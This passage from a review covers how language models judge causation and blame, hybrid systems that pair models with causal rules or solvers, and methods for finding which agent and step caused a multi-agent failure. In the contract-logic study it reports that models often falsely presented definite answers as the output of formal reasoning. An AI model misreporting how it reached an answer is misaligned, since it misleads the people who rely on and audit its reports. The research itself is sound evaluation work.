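Xiang and colleagues suggest that internet text may emphasise results over effort, or that models may be poor at working out how a failure could have become a success, but they tested neither explanation. All ten models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer models may behave differently.

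### Causes the story does not mention

In the box-lifting game, people's judgments seem more sensible than the models', but Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026) found cases in which models reasoned more consistently than people. In *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, they compared more than 20 models with 48 university students on questions about two independent causes of one effect. The two approvals in the lost backup have the same structure, called a collider.

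Suppose two reviewers, Priya and Tom, each independently approve half of all requests, either approval is enough to delete the backup, and nothing else can delete it. If the backup is gone and Priya refused, Tom must have approved. If Priya approved, her approval already explains the loss, and the probability that Tom approved falls back to 50%. This drop from 100% to 50% is an example of explaining away. In the study's own stories, which were about weather, economics and sociology, people's estimates dropped by only about 10 percentage points, and most models' estimates dropped by much more. People, unlike most models, also tended to think that one cause made the other more or less likely, even though the instructions described the causes as independent.

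The researchers described each judge's assumptions with a standard formula:

P(effect) = 1 − (1 − b)(1 − m₁)^C₁(1 − m₂)^C₂

C₁ and C₂ are 1 if the cause is present and 0 if not, m₁ and m₂ are their strengths, and b is the probability that something unmentioned produces the effect. If b is 0.1 and both strengths are 0.8, the effect is 82% likely with one cause present and 96% likely with both. To measure how much a judge relied on the stated causes, the researchers subtracted b from the average of m₁ and m₂. Most models scored higher than people, and Gemini 2.5 Pro came close to the maximum of 1.

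Neither approach is always better. The stories did not specify the strengths of the causes or the background probability, so the questions had no single correct numerical answers, and the instructions did not say whether to consider unmentioned causes. Relying only on the stated causes is useful for working out what follows from a complete account, but risky with an incident report, which may leave out the engineer or the cloud provider. An auditor could ask the model separately what else might have caused the harm.

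### Illness, gender and status

Averages can also make models look more human-like than they are. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, people rated patients' responsibility for harmful habits at 4.42 out of 5 on average, and 19 model configurations averaged 4.43. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, also stayed close to people's ratings of responsibility for the resulting disease and for being deprived of care. The other models gave noticeably lower ratings on these two questions, which a test that asked only about habits would have missed. The models also rated patients who had given up the habit as less responsible, and this difference was larger for disease and deprivation than for the habit itself.

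None of these comparisons tests whether a party's name, gender or status changes the verdict. SAB-Bench gives the characters in its template stories random names and genders, but its published results are broken down only by relationship and by factor. *Reinforcing intensive motherhood* comes closer by testing two models for gender bias in how they allocate parental responsibilities. The caregiver's role accounted for about 14% of the variation in scores, and the pattern did not differ significantly between the models. The study covers duties rather than blame for a harmful event, but a model that expects more of mothers could also blame a mother more than a father for the same lapse, because judgments of blame depend partly on duty.

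Swapping Priya's and Tom's names would test for such bias directly. The effect of status is harder to test because a senior reviewer may really have more authority and stricter duties. The two versions of the story would need to give the reviewer the same duties and powers and differ only in something like a prestigious title.

### Whether software should match people

One argument for matching human judgments is that blame can't be measured without them. A formal model can show whether the loss depended on an approval, but not how much blame a careless reviewer deserves. People affected by a verdict are also more likely to accept it if it reflects considerations they recognise. Xiang and colleagues point out that team members are more willing to contribute when others recognise their effort and reward it fairly. A tool that counted only output would discourage people who tried hard but had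 less ability.

The main argument against aligning models with human judgments is that people make mistakes that software should not copy. John's hidden cocaine, for example, made people more likely to name him as the primary cause of the crash. Almeida and colleagues say AI systems could become more moral than people, in which case aligning them with human judgments would make them less moral. Nie and colleagues report "agreement" instead of "accuracy" because they don't assume that more agreement is better. In their dilemmas, people were more accepting of harm when it also saved the person making the decision, while several models tended to be less accepting. The researchers suggest that this difference may be desirable.

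People often disagree. In *MoCa*, 75 of the 206 stories were ambiguous, with between 40% and 60% of people answering "yes". A single "yes" or "no" cannot represent people's judgments of such a story, and a model that gives the same answer on every run does not show the disagreement. A tool meant to reflect public opinion should report how divided people are likely to be.

How closely software should match human judgments depends on its purpose. A company that wants to predict how the public will react to an incident needs software that reproduces people's judgments, including their biases. An auditor needs software that responds as people do to relevant differences, such as effort and duty, but ignores differences that shouldn't matter, such as a party's name or an irrelevant motive. A benchmark for auditors could score responses to the two kinds of difference separately, so that copying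 a human bias would lower a model's score.

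## Language models combined with explicit causal rules

Hybrid systems use a language model to find the events in a story and judge matters such as whether someone broke a rule. A fixed algorithm then turns those judgments into a verdict. This makes visible how the facts are combined, which is hidden when a language model works alone, and people don't have to supply the facts themselves, as they do with formal definitions alone. The algorithm still has to combine the judgments well, and the fixed rule in Yu and colleagues' tests may not have done so.

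Zhang, Cong and colleagues (2025) presented a system of this kind in *AC-REASON* and renamed it HCR-Reasoner in a 2026 revision. The system answers "Did X cause Y?" questions and aims to give the answer most people would.

### Janet, Kate and the unoiled machine

In one of the stories, Janet works in a factory's maintenance department and is responsible for oiling the machines. Kate works in human resources. She knows how to oil the machines, but it isn't her job, even if Janet fails to do it. One day Janet forgets to oil an important machine. Kate notices and doesn't oil it either, and the machine breaks down a few days later. Did Kate's failure to oil the machine cause the breakdown?

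First, the language model lists the outcome and the events that contributed to it. It notes whether each one happened, in what order, and which event the question is about. Here the contributing events are the two omissions. The model then judges five factors for each event:

| Factor | What the model has to decide | Kate's omission | Janet's omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | Would the outcome have followed even if the other events had gone differently? | No | No |
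| Necessary | Would the outcome have failed to happen without this event? | Yes | Yes |
| Actual cause | Does the event meet Halpern's 2015 definition? | Yes | Yes |
| Norm violation | Did the event break a rule or depart from what is normal? | No | Yes |
| Intention | Did someone knowingly do something with a foreseeable bad result? | Yes | No |

Finally, the algorithm treats the two omissions as joint causes. Neither was sufficient, because the other woman could still have oiled the machine. A joint cause counts if it violated a norm or was intentional. Kate knew that the machine had no oil, so the answer is yes.

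"Intention" here is closer to what Yu and colleagues call foreknowledge, since nothing in the story suggests that Kate wanted the machine to break.

### The rules and what they assume

The algorithm has four branches:

| Type of event | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Necessary and sufficient | It is a cause. |
| Sufficient but not necessary, so there were alternatives | If the alternatives happened at different times, only the earliest is a cause. If they happened together, the language model compares them on norm violation and intention, and the event is a cause if no other is more responsible. |
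| An actual cause but not sufficient, so it needed other events | It is a cause if it violated a norm or was intentional. Otherwise, it is a cause only if the language model finds it more responsible than every other joint cause, judging by their order in time. |
| Neither sufficient nor an actual cause | It is not a cause. |

Several of these rules are open to dispute. Kate had no duty to oil the machine, so Pisano and colleagues' legal program would not hold her liable. HCR-Reasoner determines causation, not liability, but a user who wanted to know whom to hold responsible could easily miss the difference. The norm factor also combines what is forbidden with what is unusual. If a company's written rules require reviewers to read proposals before approving them but nobody does, a reviewer who follows the rules is behaving unusually.

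The prompt's rule about time order has the language model compare joint causes only by their order, but doesn't specify whether earlier or later events are more responsible. In one published explanation, the model assigns more responsibility to a man's step onto a slippery patch because it came later and was closer to the damage. In another, it assigns more to an earlier event because it came first.

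The rules have a more serious problem with the lost backup. Priya's approval was not necessary, because Tom also approved, and it was not sufficient, because the backup would have survived if the engineer had protected it. Zhang and colleagues also label events like her approval as not actual causes. In their basketball story, either of two shots is enough to win a bet, and they label neither shot an actual cause. Read literally, the rules therefore imply that neither reviewer is responsible for the loss.

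A language model might instead take the unprotected backup and the proposal for granted and call each approval sufficient. The rule for alternatives would then make Priya the only cause if she approved first. That is correct if the system deleted the files as soon as she approved, but wrong if it waited for both approvals.

### From 133 examples to 1,093

Zhang and colleagues first tested HCR-Reasoner on the causal judgment task from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of tasks that were difficult for earlier language models. The task has 187 yes-or-no questions about causation and intention, with answers drawn from experiments on people. HCR-Reasoner raised GPT-4's accuracy on the causation questions from 62.5% to 74.6%, but accuracy on the intention questions fell from 80.2% to 78.3%.

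To build a larger test, HCR-Bench, the researchers removed the intention questions, corrected flawed stories and labelled the factors by hand. They then had a language model expand the 133 remaining examples into 1,093. The model moved each story to a new setting without changing its causal structure or labels, added and removed details, and reorganised the text.

Rewriting a story can make its old labels wrong. In one seed story, a machine short-circuits because two wires touch a battery at the same time. The black wire is supposed to touch the battery and the red one isn't, so the reference answer is that the black wire did not cause the short circuit. In the rewritten version, two open valves flood a greenhouse. Valve A keeps the black wire's labels, including the one for no norm violation, and the answer "no". But in the new story, someone left both valves open by mistake, so leaving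 Valve A open seems to violate a norm too, and by HCR-Reasoner's rules the answer should be "yes".

The researchers checked the labels with the same algorithm that HCR-Reasoner uses. This check can detect an answer that doesn't follow from its factors, but not a wrong factor that leads to a matching wrong answer, as with Valve A. The check also probably biases HCR-Bench towards systems that use this algorithm.

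The table shows accuracy, in percent, as the researchers added each stage:

| Model | Direct answer | Events only | Events and factors | With the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 63.8 | 62.3 | 64.3 | 71.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63.7 | 58.8 | 60.9 | 70.5 |
| GPT-4o | 58.7 | 58.3 | 58.5 | 68.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63.5 | 67.3 | 65.9 | 67.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 64.9 | 64.4 | 68.0 | 67.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.1 | 58.3 | 58.9 | 69.7 |
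| QwQ-32B | 55.0 | 56.2 | 56.1 | 67.2 |

The algorithm accounts for most of the improvement in five of these models, but it didn't help Qwen2.5-72B. Each figure comes from a single run, so differences of about a point mean little. The models are also old by late 2026, and newer ones might gain more or less.

The seven models tested on event extraction found 94% to 97% of the causal events and 91% to 96% of the outcomes, so most errors arise later, when a model judges the factors or the algorithm combines them. Finding the engineer's omission in a real incident report would be harder, because the test stories are short and the question points to the event in dispute.

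DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which reason at length before answering, had the lowest scores without HCR-Reasoner and gained the most from it. One possible reason is that they apply a stricter idea of causation than the one behind the labels. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did this with a story about two gardeners, Alex and Benni, whose employer tells them to use only one fertiliser. Alex directs Benni to the wrong can, and the plants dry up because they receive two different chemicals. Claude reasoned that the plants would have survived without Benni's act, so Benni caused the damage. This applies the but-for test correctly, but the reference answer is that Benni did not cause the damage. With HCR-Reasoner, Claude gave the reference answer. Some of the gains may therefore come from learning the convention behind the labels rather than from better causal reasoning.

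### Why people score only 70%

On the BIG-Bench Hard questions, people averaged 69.6%, while GPT-4 with HCR-Reasoner reached 75.5%. On a sample of 100 questions from HCR-Bench, four people scored between 60% and 69%, averaging 65.75%. These figures don't show that the software understands causation better than people do.

The BIG-Bench Hard labels turn a divided vote into a single yes or no. For the factory story in *Causal Stories*, the online version of Nie and colleagues' collection, 64% of 25 people said that Janet's omission caused the breakdown. The label is "yes", so the 36% who said no count as wrong. If every question divided people this way, the average person would score 64%, while a program that always predicted the majority would score 100%. A program that exceeds the human average is therefore better at predicting the majority answer than a typical person is. The best person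 in the BIG-Bench Hard comparison scored 100%.

Inherited labels, as well as split votes, may partly explain the lower human score on HCR-Bench. Its rewritten stories keep the answers from the seeds, so a person who disagreed with the label for Valve A would lose a point.

The votes also show that people notice the facts that HCR-Reasoner uses. In a version of the factory story that doesn't say Kate noticed the missing oil, only 24% called her omission the reason for the breakdown. Because this version has no norm violation and no intention, HCR-Reasoner's verdict on Kate would depend on the order of events. The verdict would match the majority if the language model gave more weight to earlier events, but might not if the model gave more weight to later ones.

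### Can a user trust the explanation?

HCR-Reasoner usually explains its verdict with a template, for example that an event is a cause because it is an actual cause and either violated a norm or was intentional. This is more useful than a yes or no alone, because a user who disagrees can see which judgment to challenge. In the fertiliser story, Zhang and colleagues argue that Benni violated no norm because he followed what Alex had told him. Someone who thinks the employer's instruction was the relevant norm can change that one factor, and the verdict becomes yes.

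However, the template explains only how the algorithm used the factors, not why the language model gave them those values. Zhang and colleagues also estimated how much each factor affected the accuracy of the verdicts. They expected every factor except necessity to matter, since the algorithm uses necessity mainly to choose a branch. Only Qwen2.5-72B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet fitted this pattern well. GPT-4, which had the highest accuracy, depended heavily on necessity and made little use of actual causation. The researchers interpret this as a shortcut.

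The algorithm applies the same rules whichever model supplies the factors, so GPT-4 could not skip a rule. A more likely problem is that the explanation gives a false reason for a correct verdict, since the algorithm's verdicts were often right even when some of the factors behind them were wrong. An auditor should therefore check the factors against the text even when the verdict seems right. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a language model alone isn't reliable enough to identify actual causes and that the system needs a more formal component.

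### Translating a story for a solver

Other systems use a solver, a program that works out what follows from a set of formal statements. They differ in how much of the formal model the language model writes. In Liepiņa and colleagues' legal model checker, people write all of it. In *Machina Pauliana* (2026), which covers a Dutch insolvency claim for undoing transactions that harmed creditors, the language model decides only whether the facts meet each legal criterion, and a hand-written program computes the verdict from those answers. One wrong answer about what a party knew can reverse the verdict. The researchers tested the whole system on only ten cases.

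*Towards Trustworthy Legal AI through LLM Agents and Formal Reasoning* (2025) presents L4L, a system in which one language model acts for the prosecution and another for the defence. Each extracts facts and proposes statutes, and a solver checks them for consistency. A third model then writes the ruling, so an auditor also has to check that the ruling matches the solver's result. *Neuro-Symbolic AI for Korean Criminal Law* (2026) describes SOLAR, in which language models translate the statutes themselves into formal rules.

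*Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (Wong, Collins and colleagues, 2025) leaves even more to the language model. The model reads a story about a sports contest, adds background knowledge, specifies which variables depend on which, and writes a probabilistic program. Standard statistical inference then answers questions such as who will win the next match. These answers matched people's judgments better than the same language model's direct answers did. The stories involved no blame, but a similar program could represent a reviewer's uncertainty about what a colleague would do.

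| System | Left to the language model | Done by a fixed program |
|---|---|---|
| *Machina Pauliana* | Whether each legal criterion is met | The verdict |
| HCR-Reasoner | The events, five factors and some comparisons of responsibility | The choice of branch and most verdicts |
| L4L | The facts, the proposed statutes and the written ruling | Checks for consistency |
| SOLAR | Formal versions of the statutes | Applying the rules to the facts |
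| Wong and colleagues' system | The variables, causal links and probabilities | Statistical inference |

A solver can give a wrong answer if the language model translates the text incorrectly. If the model wrote that the loss of the backup required both approvals, when either one was enough, the solver would validly infer from this false equation that each reviewer could have prevented the loss alone. *CPUNeSy* (2026) similarly warns that a model can misread a contract or a clinical note even when the later inference passes every check. Restricting the model to links that the text states, as *Causal Cartographer* (2025) does with news stories, reduces guessing. But a model restricted this way would find no links in the lost backup story, which only implies them.

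*Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) tested how translating non-disclosure agreements into logic affects language models' accuracy. Five models judged whether a contract supported a statement, contradicted it or left it open. They answered directly, translated the text into logic and reported what a solver would conclude, or passed the translation to a real solver. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 63.1% when it answered directly, 83.0% when it imitated the solver and 74.5% with the real one. The other four models did worse with the real solver than with direct answers, partly because between 6% and 29% of their translations were unusable.

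All five models scored higher when they imitated the solver than when they used it, but they often falsely reported a definite answer as the result of formal reasoning when the real solver showed that the translation left the question open. The rate of these false reports ranged from 15.3% for GPT-OSS-120B to 52.5% for Qwen2.5-72B, or 28.6% for Qwen without its unusable translations. An attribution tool should therefore run the solver and show its actual output, even if imitation scores better on a benchmark.

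*AUDITA* works from signed records in which each message lists the earlier messages its sender acted on, so it doesn't have to translate prose. Its verdicts still depend on choices that no record can settle, such as the standard for what each party had to do. Changing only that standard, while keeping the causal facts the same, changed 69.8% of the findings on culpability.

People can check a translation more easily if they don't have to read code. *Scaling Causal Reasoning with Increasingly Complex Causal Simulators* (2026) includes a method for turning a causal model back into plain language, with a paragraph for each variable. An investigator could compare that description with the original report and notice, for example, that the model wrongly requires two approvals instead of one.

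Wang and colleagues suggest using the solver to find the smallest set of extra assumptions that would settle an open question, then asking a lawyer whether to accept them. In the lost backup case, the report might not show whether the system deleted the files before or after Tom approved. The tool could report that Tom's part in the loss depends on this fact and prompt the investigator to check the deletion time, instead of letting the language model fill in the answer.

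## Finding the AI agent and the step that caused a failure

When AI agents fail at a task, their developers usually have a trace to examine. Failure attribution means naming the AI agent and the step in the trace that caused the failure. In some ways this is easier than judging an incident report, because the steps are already in order and there are only a few candidates. But an ordinary program often stops with an error message where it fails, whereas an AI agent can carry on after a bad decision. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) notes that the consequences may only become visible many steps later.

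### Two definitions of the responsible step

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, introduced the task together with a benchmark called Who&When. Its target is the decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, write this as

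i* = min{i : Z(τᵢ) = 0},

where τᵢ is the run that would have followed if the AI agent had acted correctly at step i, and Z is 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one. This amounts to applying the but-for test to every step and choosing the earliest step that passes.

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a different definition for its benchmark, TraceElephant. The step that caused a failure is the earliest point at which failure became inevitable. If another AI agent is supposed to catch a mistake, the run is still recoverable until that agent fails to catch it.

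The definitions disagree about this invented trace, in which AI agents do all the work in a version of the lost backup case:

| Step | AI agent | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | Asks for a list of files that are safe to delete |
| 2 | Scanner | Lists the only backup as a temporary copy |
| 3 | Checker | Approves the list without comparing it with the backup register, which is its job |
| 4 | Deleter | Deletes every file on the list |

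Correcting either step 2 or step 3 would have saved the backup. The scanner is responsible under Who&When's definition because its step came first, but the checker is responsible under TraceElephant's because it could still have saved the backup by doing its job.

Both answers are useful, because a developer would fix the scanner to reduce false labels and the checker to make the system work despite them. But a method that always names the scanner in such cases would be right on one benchmark and wrong on the other, so scores on the two benchmarks are not comparable.

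No step meets Who&When's definition if two separate mistakes were each enough to cause the failure, because correcting only one of them doesn't prevent it. TraceElephant's formal definition requires every feasible continuation to fail, but a language model's output varies from run to run, so a lucky success is nearly always possible. In practice, annotators have to judge when recovery stopped being realistic.

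### Who&When and its first scores

Who&When contains 184 failed runs. In the 126 "algorithm-generated" runs, a program called CaptainAgent assembled a team of AI agents for the task. The 58 "hand-crafted" runs come from Magentic-One, a system that people designed, in which an orchestrator directs AI agents that browse the web, read files and run code. The tasks are questions that require research and tool use. Chen and colleagues count an average of about 10 calls to a language model in the algorithm-generated runs and about 29 in the hand-crafted ones. Experts agreed, over several rounds of annotation, on the AI agent and step responsible for each failure.

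Zhang, Yin and colleagues tested three ways of prompting a language model to find the error:

- **All at once.** The model reads the whole trace and names an AI agent and a step.
- **Step by step.** The model reads one more step at a time and stops when it judges that the latest step contains the decisive error.
- **Binary search.** The model decides which half of the trace contains the error, then which half of that half, until one step remains.

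The best results in 2025 were 53.5% accuracy for finding the AI agent and 14.2% for finding the step. On short runs, random guessing can do better than prompting. In Liao and colleagues' comparison, it finds the right step in 19.1% of the algorithm-generated runs, compared with 15.9% to 17.8% for the three prompting methods.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues concluded on their project page that failure attribution needs more than stronger reasoning or larger models. Newer models have since done much better with plain prompts, which weakens that conclusion, but they still fail to identify the exact step that caused the failure about half the time or more.

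### Newer models on a small test

In October 2026, Zheng, Wu and colleagues, in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, published results for several newer models on part of Who&When. The table gives accuracy in percent:

| Model | Hand-crafted: AI agent | Hand-crafted: step | Algorithm-generated: AI agent | Algorithm-generated: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
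| Claude Opus 5 | 82.1 | 35.7 | 66.7 | 50.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.6 | 39.3 | 61.9 | 46.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 67.9 | 28.6 | 57.1 | 42.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 67.9 | 35.7 | 65.1 | 52.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.1 | 25.0 | 61.9 | 50.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46.4 | 0.0 | 30.2 | 12.7 |

The test was small. Every hand-crafted score is a multiple of 1/28, and every algorithm-generated score is a multiple of 1/63. Opus 5 therefore named the right AI agent in 23 of 28 hand-crafted runs and the right step in 10 of 28. The 95% confidence intervals are about 64% to 92% for the AI agent and 21% to 54% for the step. Opus 4.8's apparent lead over Opus 5 in naming the right step in hand-crafted runs comes from a single run.

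Even with these margins, naming the AI agent in the hand-crafted runs is clearly easier than naming the step. A run has only a few AI agents, but each may act many times, so a method can choose the wrong step and still name the right AI agent. Developers need the step more, because knowing only that the orchestrator made a mistake doesn't help them much when it acted 15 times in the run.

### Information that small models don't report

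Zheng and colleagues also asked whether small models fail because they lack the information they need or because they don't use it in their answers. They trained probes, the same kind of simple classifier that Yu and colleagues used to look for intention and obligation. The probe takes a model's hidden state at the end of each step as input and scores the step. The step with the highest score is the predicted cause of the failure.

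With the best of three prompting methods, Qwen2.5-7B identified the right step in 14.3% of the algorithm-generated runs, while a probe on its hidden states identified it in 47.6%. On the hand-crafted runs, the figures were 7.1% and 28.6%. Probes found the step more often than prompting did for all seven small models.

Zheng and colleagues interpret this as information that the models encode but do not output. But the probes, unlike the prompted models, were trained on labelled failures, so they could have learned that decisive errors tend to come early, or that certain AI agents make most of them. Comparing the probes with a classifier given only each step's position and the AI agent's name would show how much of the gap such patterns explain.

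Grafting tries to get the information into the model's answer. It uses attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information from one place in the text to another:

1. On labelled examples, the researchers find "locator" heads, which put most of their attention on the step that caused the failure.
2. They find "writer" heads, which contribute most to the step number that the model gives as its answer.
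3. On a new trace, the locator heads vote for the step they attend to most.
4. The researchers then adjust the writer heads to make the winning step's number a more likely answer.

Grafting raised Qwen2.5-7B's step accuracy from 14.3% to 30.2% on the algorithm-generated runs, but only from 7.1% to 10.7% on the hand-crafted ones, where it got one more run right. Grafting needs access to a model's internals, so outside developers can't use it on models such as Opus 5.

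### Checking each step against constraints

Other methods give the language model more structure. *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) starts by listing constraints that a correct run must satisfy. A language model derives some of them from the tool descriptions and any written policy, and others from the task and the trace so far. Each constraint specifies when it applies and what must then be true.

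In one AgentRx example, an AI agent looks up a product and tells the customer that 11 T-shirt options are available. AgentRx writes a constraint that the number must match the tool's output, recounts the options and records a violation with the evidence. In the backup trace, a constraint could require that no file on the deletion list appears in the backup register, and step 2 would violate it.

In a second call, a language model reads the trace and the log of violations. It looks for the first step whose violations are enough to explain the failure, and can disregard a violation that seems irrelevant. A developer can check each entry in the log without trusting the model's final answer.

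Barke and colleagues tested AgentRx with GPT-5 on 170 failed runs. This table gives step accuracy in percent:

| Runs | Judge without AgentRx's additions | Best AgentRx setting |
|---|---|---|
| 39 retail service tasks | 29.9 | 42.7 |
| 42 cloud incidents | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| 44 Magentic-One tasks | 32.6 | 36.4 |
| 45 runs from Who&When and another collection | 51.9 | 61.5 |

The paper reports an average relative improvement of 75% over an adapted Who&When method. The gains over the same judge used alone are smaller, and choosing the best setting for each set of runs somewhat inflates them. For the cloud incidents, the best setting used a checklist of failure types and no constraint violations.

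Violations can also mislead the judge. In one run, the orchestrator wrongly assumed that a PDF had downloaded and based its plan on that. AgentRx focused on a safety block at step 51, which was real but came after the decisive error. The cheaper version of the method costs about 18 cents per run, compared with 5 cents for the judge alone.

### Tracing how an error spreads

Liao and colleagues' method, EMFA, aims to separate the original error from its later effects. It works backwards and then forwards through the trace:

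1. It finds the step where the failure becomes visible. In the backup trace, this is the deletion.
2. It splits the run into subtasks and records which steps used information from which earlier steps.
3. Starting from the visible failure, it goes back through these links to collect the steps that could have contributed.
4. It goes forward through those steps and has a language model mark where an error enters, passes along, changes or gets corrected.
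5. Separately, it looks for loops in which AI agents keep trying the same thing without progress.
6. It takes at most two candidates from the spreading errors and two from the loops. A language model then judges which repair would have rescued the run.

In the backup trace, the false label enters at step 2, and steps 3 and 4 pass it on. EMFA treats a step that only passes on an error as a carrier, so it would probably choose the scanner, as Who&When's definition requires.

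On long runs, the method depends on tracing how errors spread. Without this tracing, step accuracy on the hand-crafted runs fell from 32.8% to 1.7%. Removing the search for loops barely changed accuracy on those runs but reduced it from 50.0% to 33.3% on the algorithm-generated ones.

CHIEF, the method in *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026), also turns the log into a graph, with subtasks at the top and individual steps below. It traces back from the failure by searching the graph from the top down, guided by "virtual oracles", which are standards for what the run should have achieved. In the backup trace, it could narrow the search to the subtask of choosing files before examining the scanner's step. It discards mistakes that a later step repaired and uses counterfactual reasoning to choose among the rest. A language model generates the graph, and if it invents a link, the search can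 go to the wrong part of the run.

Neither method reruns the agents, so when EMFA "verifies" that a repair would have prevented the failure, it relies on a language model's prediction.

### Training a model on known failures

*AgenTracer* (2025) trains a model with 8 billion parameters specifically for failure attribution. Labelled failures are scarce, so the researchers made their own from the runs of six multi-agent systems. They inserted a mistake into a successful run and kept the result if the run then failed, so they knew which step was decisive. For runs that had already failed, they corrected steps to find one that changed the outcome. They trained the model on the resulting examples, more than 2,000 in total, using reinforcement learning that rewarded it for finding the error.

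Liao and colleagues compare the methods on all of Who&When, without giving them the correct answer to the task. Accuracy is in percent:

| Method | Hand-crafted: AI agent | Hand-crafted: step | Algorithm-generated: AI agent | Algorithm-generated: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.0 | 4.2 | 29.1 | 19.1 |
| All at once | 48.3 | 5.2 | 59.5 | 15.9 |
| AgenTracer | 63.8 | 20.7 | 63.7 | 37.3 |
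| CHIEF | 72.4 | 29.3 | 68.8 | 45.6 |
| EMFA | 74.1 | 32.8 | 66.7 | 50.0 |

All three specialised methods clearly beat the simple prompt, but their ranking is less certain. In step accuracy on the hand-crafted runs, EMFA leads CHIEF by about two runs out of 58. Some of the other methods' scores come from their own papers, so they may reflect different language models. The choice of model can change the score considerably, as EMFA's step accuracy on these runs fell from 32.8% with GPT-4o to 24.6% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. GPT-4o is the oldest of the four models that Liao and colleagues tried, yet it did best, perhaps because they developed the prompts with it.

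Trained methods can also depend heavily on the kind of run they learned from. *ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) trained a small network on an extended version of AgenTracer's data. The network found the right step in 63.3% of new runs from the same collection, but in only 20.1% of the Who&When runs, compared with 26.6% for AgenTracer. It was more useful when its scores were shown to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose step accuracy on Who&When rose from 22.3% to 43.5%.

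Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, avoid labelled failures altogether. They compare a model that has been through reinforcement learning with its earlier version, and score an action a in situation s as

A(s, a) = β log(π(a|s) / π₀(a|s)),

where π and π₀ are the probabilities that the later and earlier versions give the action, and β is a positive constant. A low score means that training made the action less likely, which suggests that it doesn't help to complete the task. On Who&When, this approached the step accuracy of a method trained for failure attribution. It works only if both versions of the model are available.

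### Types of failure

Knowing what kind of mistake occurred can help a developer fix it. The best-known classification for multi-agent systems, MAST, sorts 14 types of failure into three groups. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes these groups as problems with the specification, misalignment between AI agents, and problems with verifying the result. In the backup trace, the checker's approval would belong to the verification group.

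AgentRx sorts runs into its own nine failure types, according to each run's decisive failure. Misreading a tool's output was the most common type, or tied for most common, in three of its four sets of runs, and accounted for about a third of the failures there. In the retail tasks, the most common type was a request that left out necessary information, which is at least partly the user's doing.

A type of failure that appears in a failed run may not have caused the run to fail. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) points out that MAST's researchers often found verification failures in successful runs too. Counting failure types shows what tends to go wrong, but fixing the most common type may not make many more runs succeed.

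### How much a fuller record helps

Who&When records what each AI agent produced but not everything it received. If the scanner labelled the backup as temporary, the log would not show whether the scanner misread the file system or received a false label from another program. Chen and colleagues estimate that developers could not reliably attribute at least 21% of Who&When's failures from such logs.

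TraceElephant's 220 failed runs also include each step's inputs, as well as the AI agents' instructions and the design of the system. To measure how much this helps, Chen and colleagues removed parts of the record and tested GPT-4o again. Their stronger method let the model look up individual steps instead of reading everything at once:

| Record | All at once: AI agent | All at once: step | With lookup: AI agent | With lookup: step |
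|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 62% | 28% | 66% | 30% |
| Without system information | 55% | 21% | 57% | 23% |
| Without inputs | 54% | 18% | 56% | 19% |
| Without either | 51% | 16% | 54% | 17% |

This is good evidence for keeping fuller records, because the runs, labels and model stay the same and only the record changes. The paper's 76% gain in step accuracy with lookup is relative, and the absolute gain is 13 percentage points. In these tests, the model also received the correct answer to the task or the results of software tests. Without that information, step accuracy with the full record fell from 30.3% to 26.1%.

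Accuracy also depends on where in the run the error occurs. In Magentic-One runs, it was 8% for errors in the first third and 52% for errors in the last third. Early planning mistakes may leave no obvious sign until much later.

### Long runs

*LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,140 failed runs of software, travel-planning and web tasks, with an average of 156 recorded steps per run. The task is to find the earliest decisive error that was never repaired. If an AI agent faithfully carries out a wrong instruction, the step that gave the instruction counts as the error. Half of the decisive errors occurred at least 48 steps before the end of the run.

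With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, five existing methods found the right step in 2.8% to 13.2% of these runs, compared with 30.4% to 36.4% in Who&When. The runs differ in task as well as length, so length may not explain the whole gap.

The researchers' own method, RCTA, raised the figure to 24.1%. It summarises the run in segments to find suspicious steps, then retrieves the original text of those steps and the instructions behind them. The model can then judge whether an AI agent introduced the error or inherited it. RCTA identified the right AI agent in 51.1% of runs, but always choosing the agent most often at fault in each kind of task would have been right in 40.3%.

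This structure still helped stronger models. On a fixed sample of 200 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol found the right step 17.0% of the time when it read everything at once and 30.0% of the time with RCTA.

### When there is no single culprit

Most of these benchmarks allow only one responsible AI agent and one step per run. This makes scoring easier, but a run often has more than one failure. Barke and colleagues marked 295 failures in 44 Magentic-One runs, and 68% of those runs had at least two. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* acknowledges that its method may not work when many small deviations add up to a failure.

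Even when one error stands out, people may disagree about which one it is. Twenty-two graduate students in computer science labelled the runs for *LongRCA Bench*. When two of them independently labelled the same run, they chose the same AI agent 66.1% of the time and the same step 40.3% of the time. In 38.1% of cases, they chose steps that were more than 20 apart. Experts later settled the disagreements, so software could match the final labels more than 40.3% of the time. But many of those labels were evidently close calls, and some answers scored as wrong may be reasonable.

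TraceElephant's three annotators agreed more often. Before discussing their answers, they had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72 on which AI agent caused the failure and 0.64 on which step did (0 is the level expected from chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

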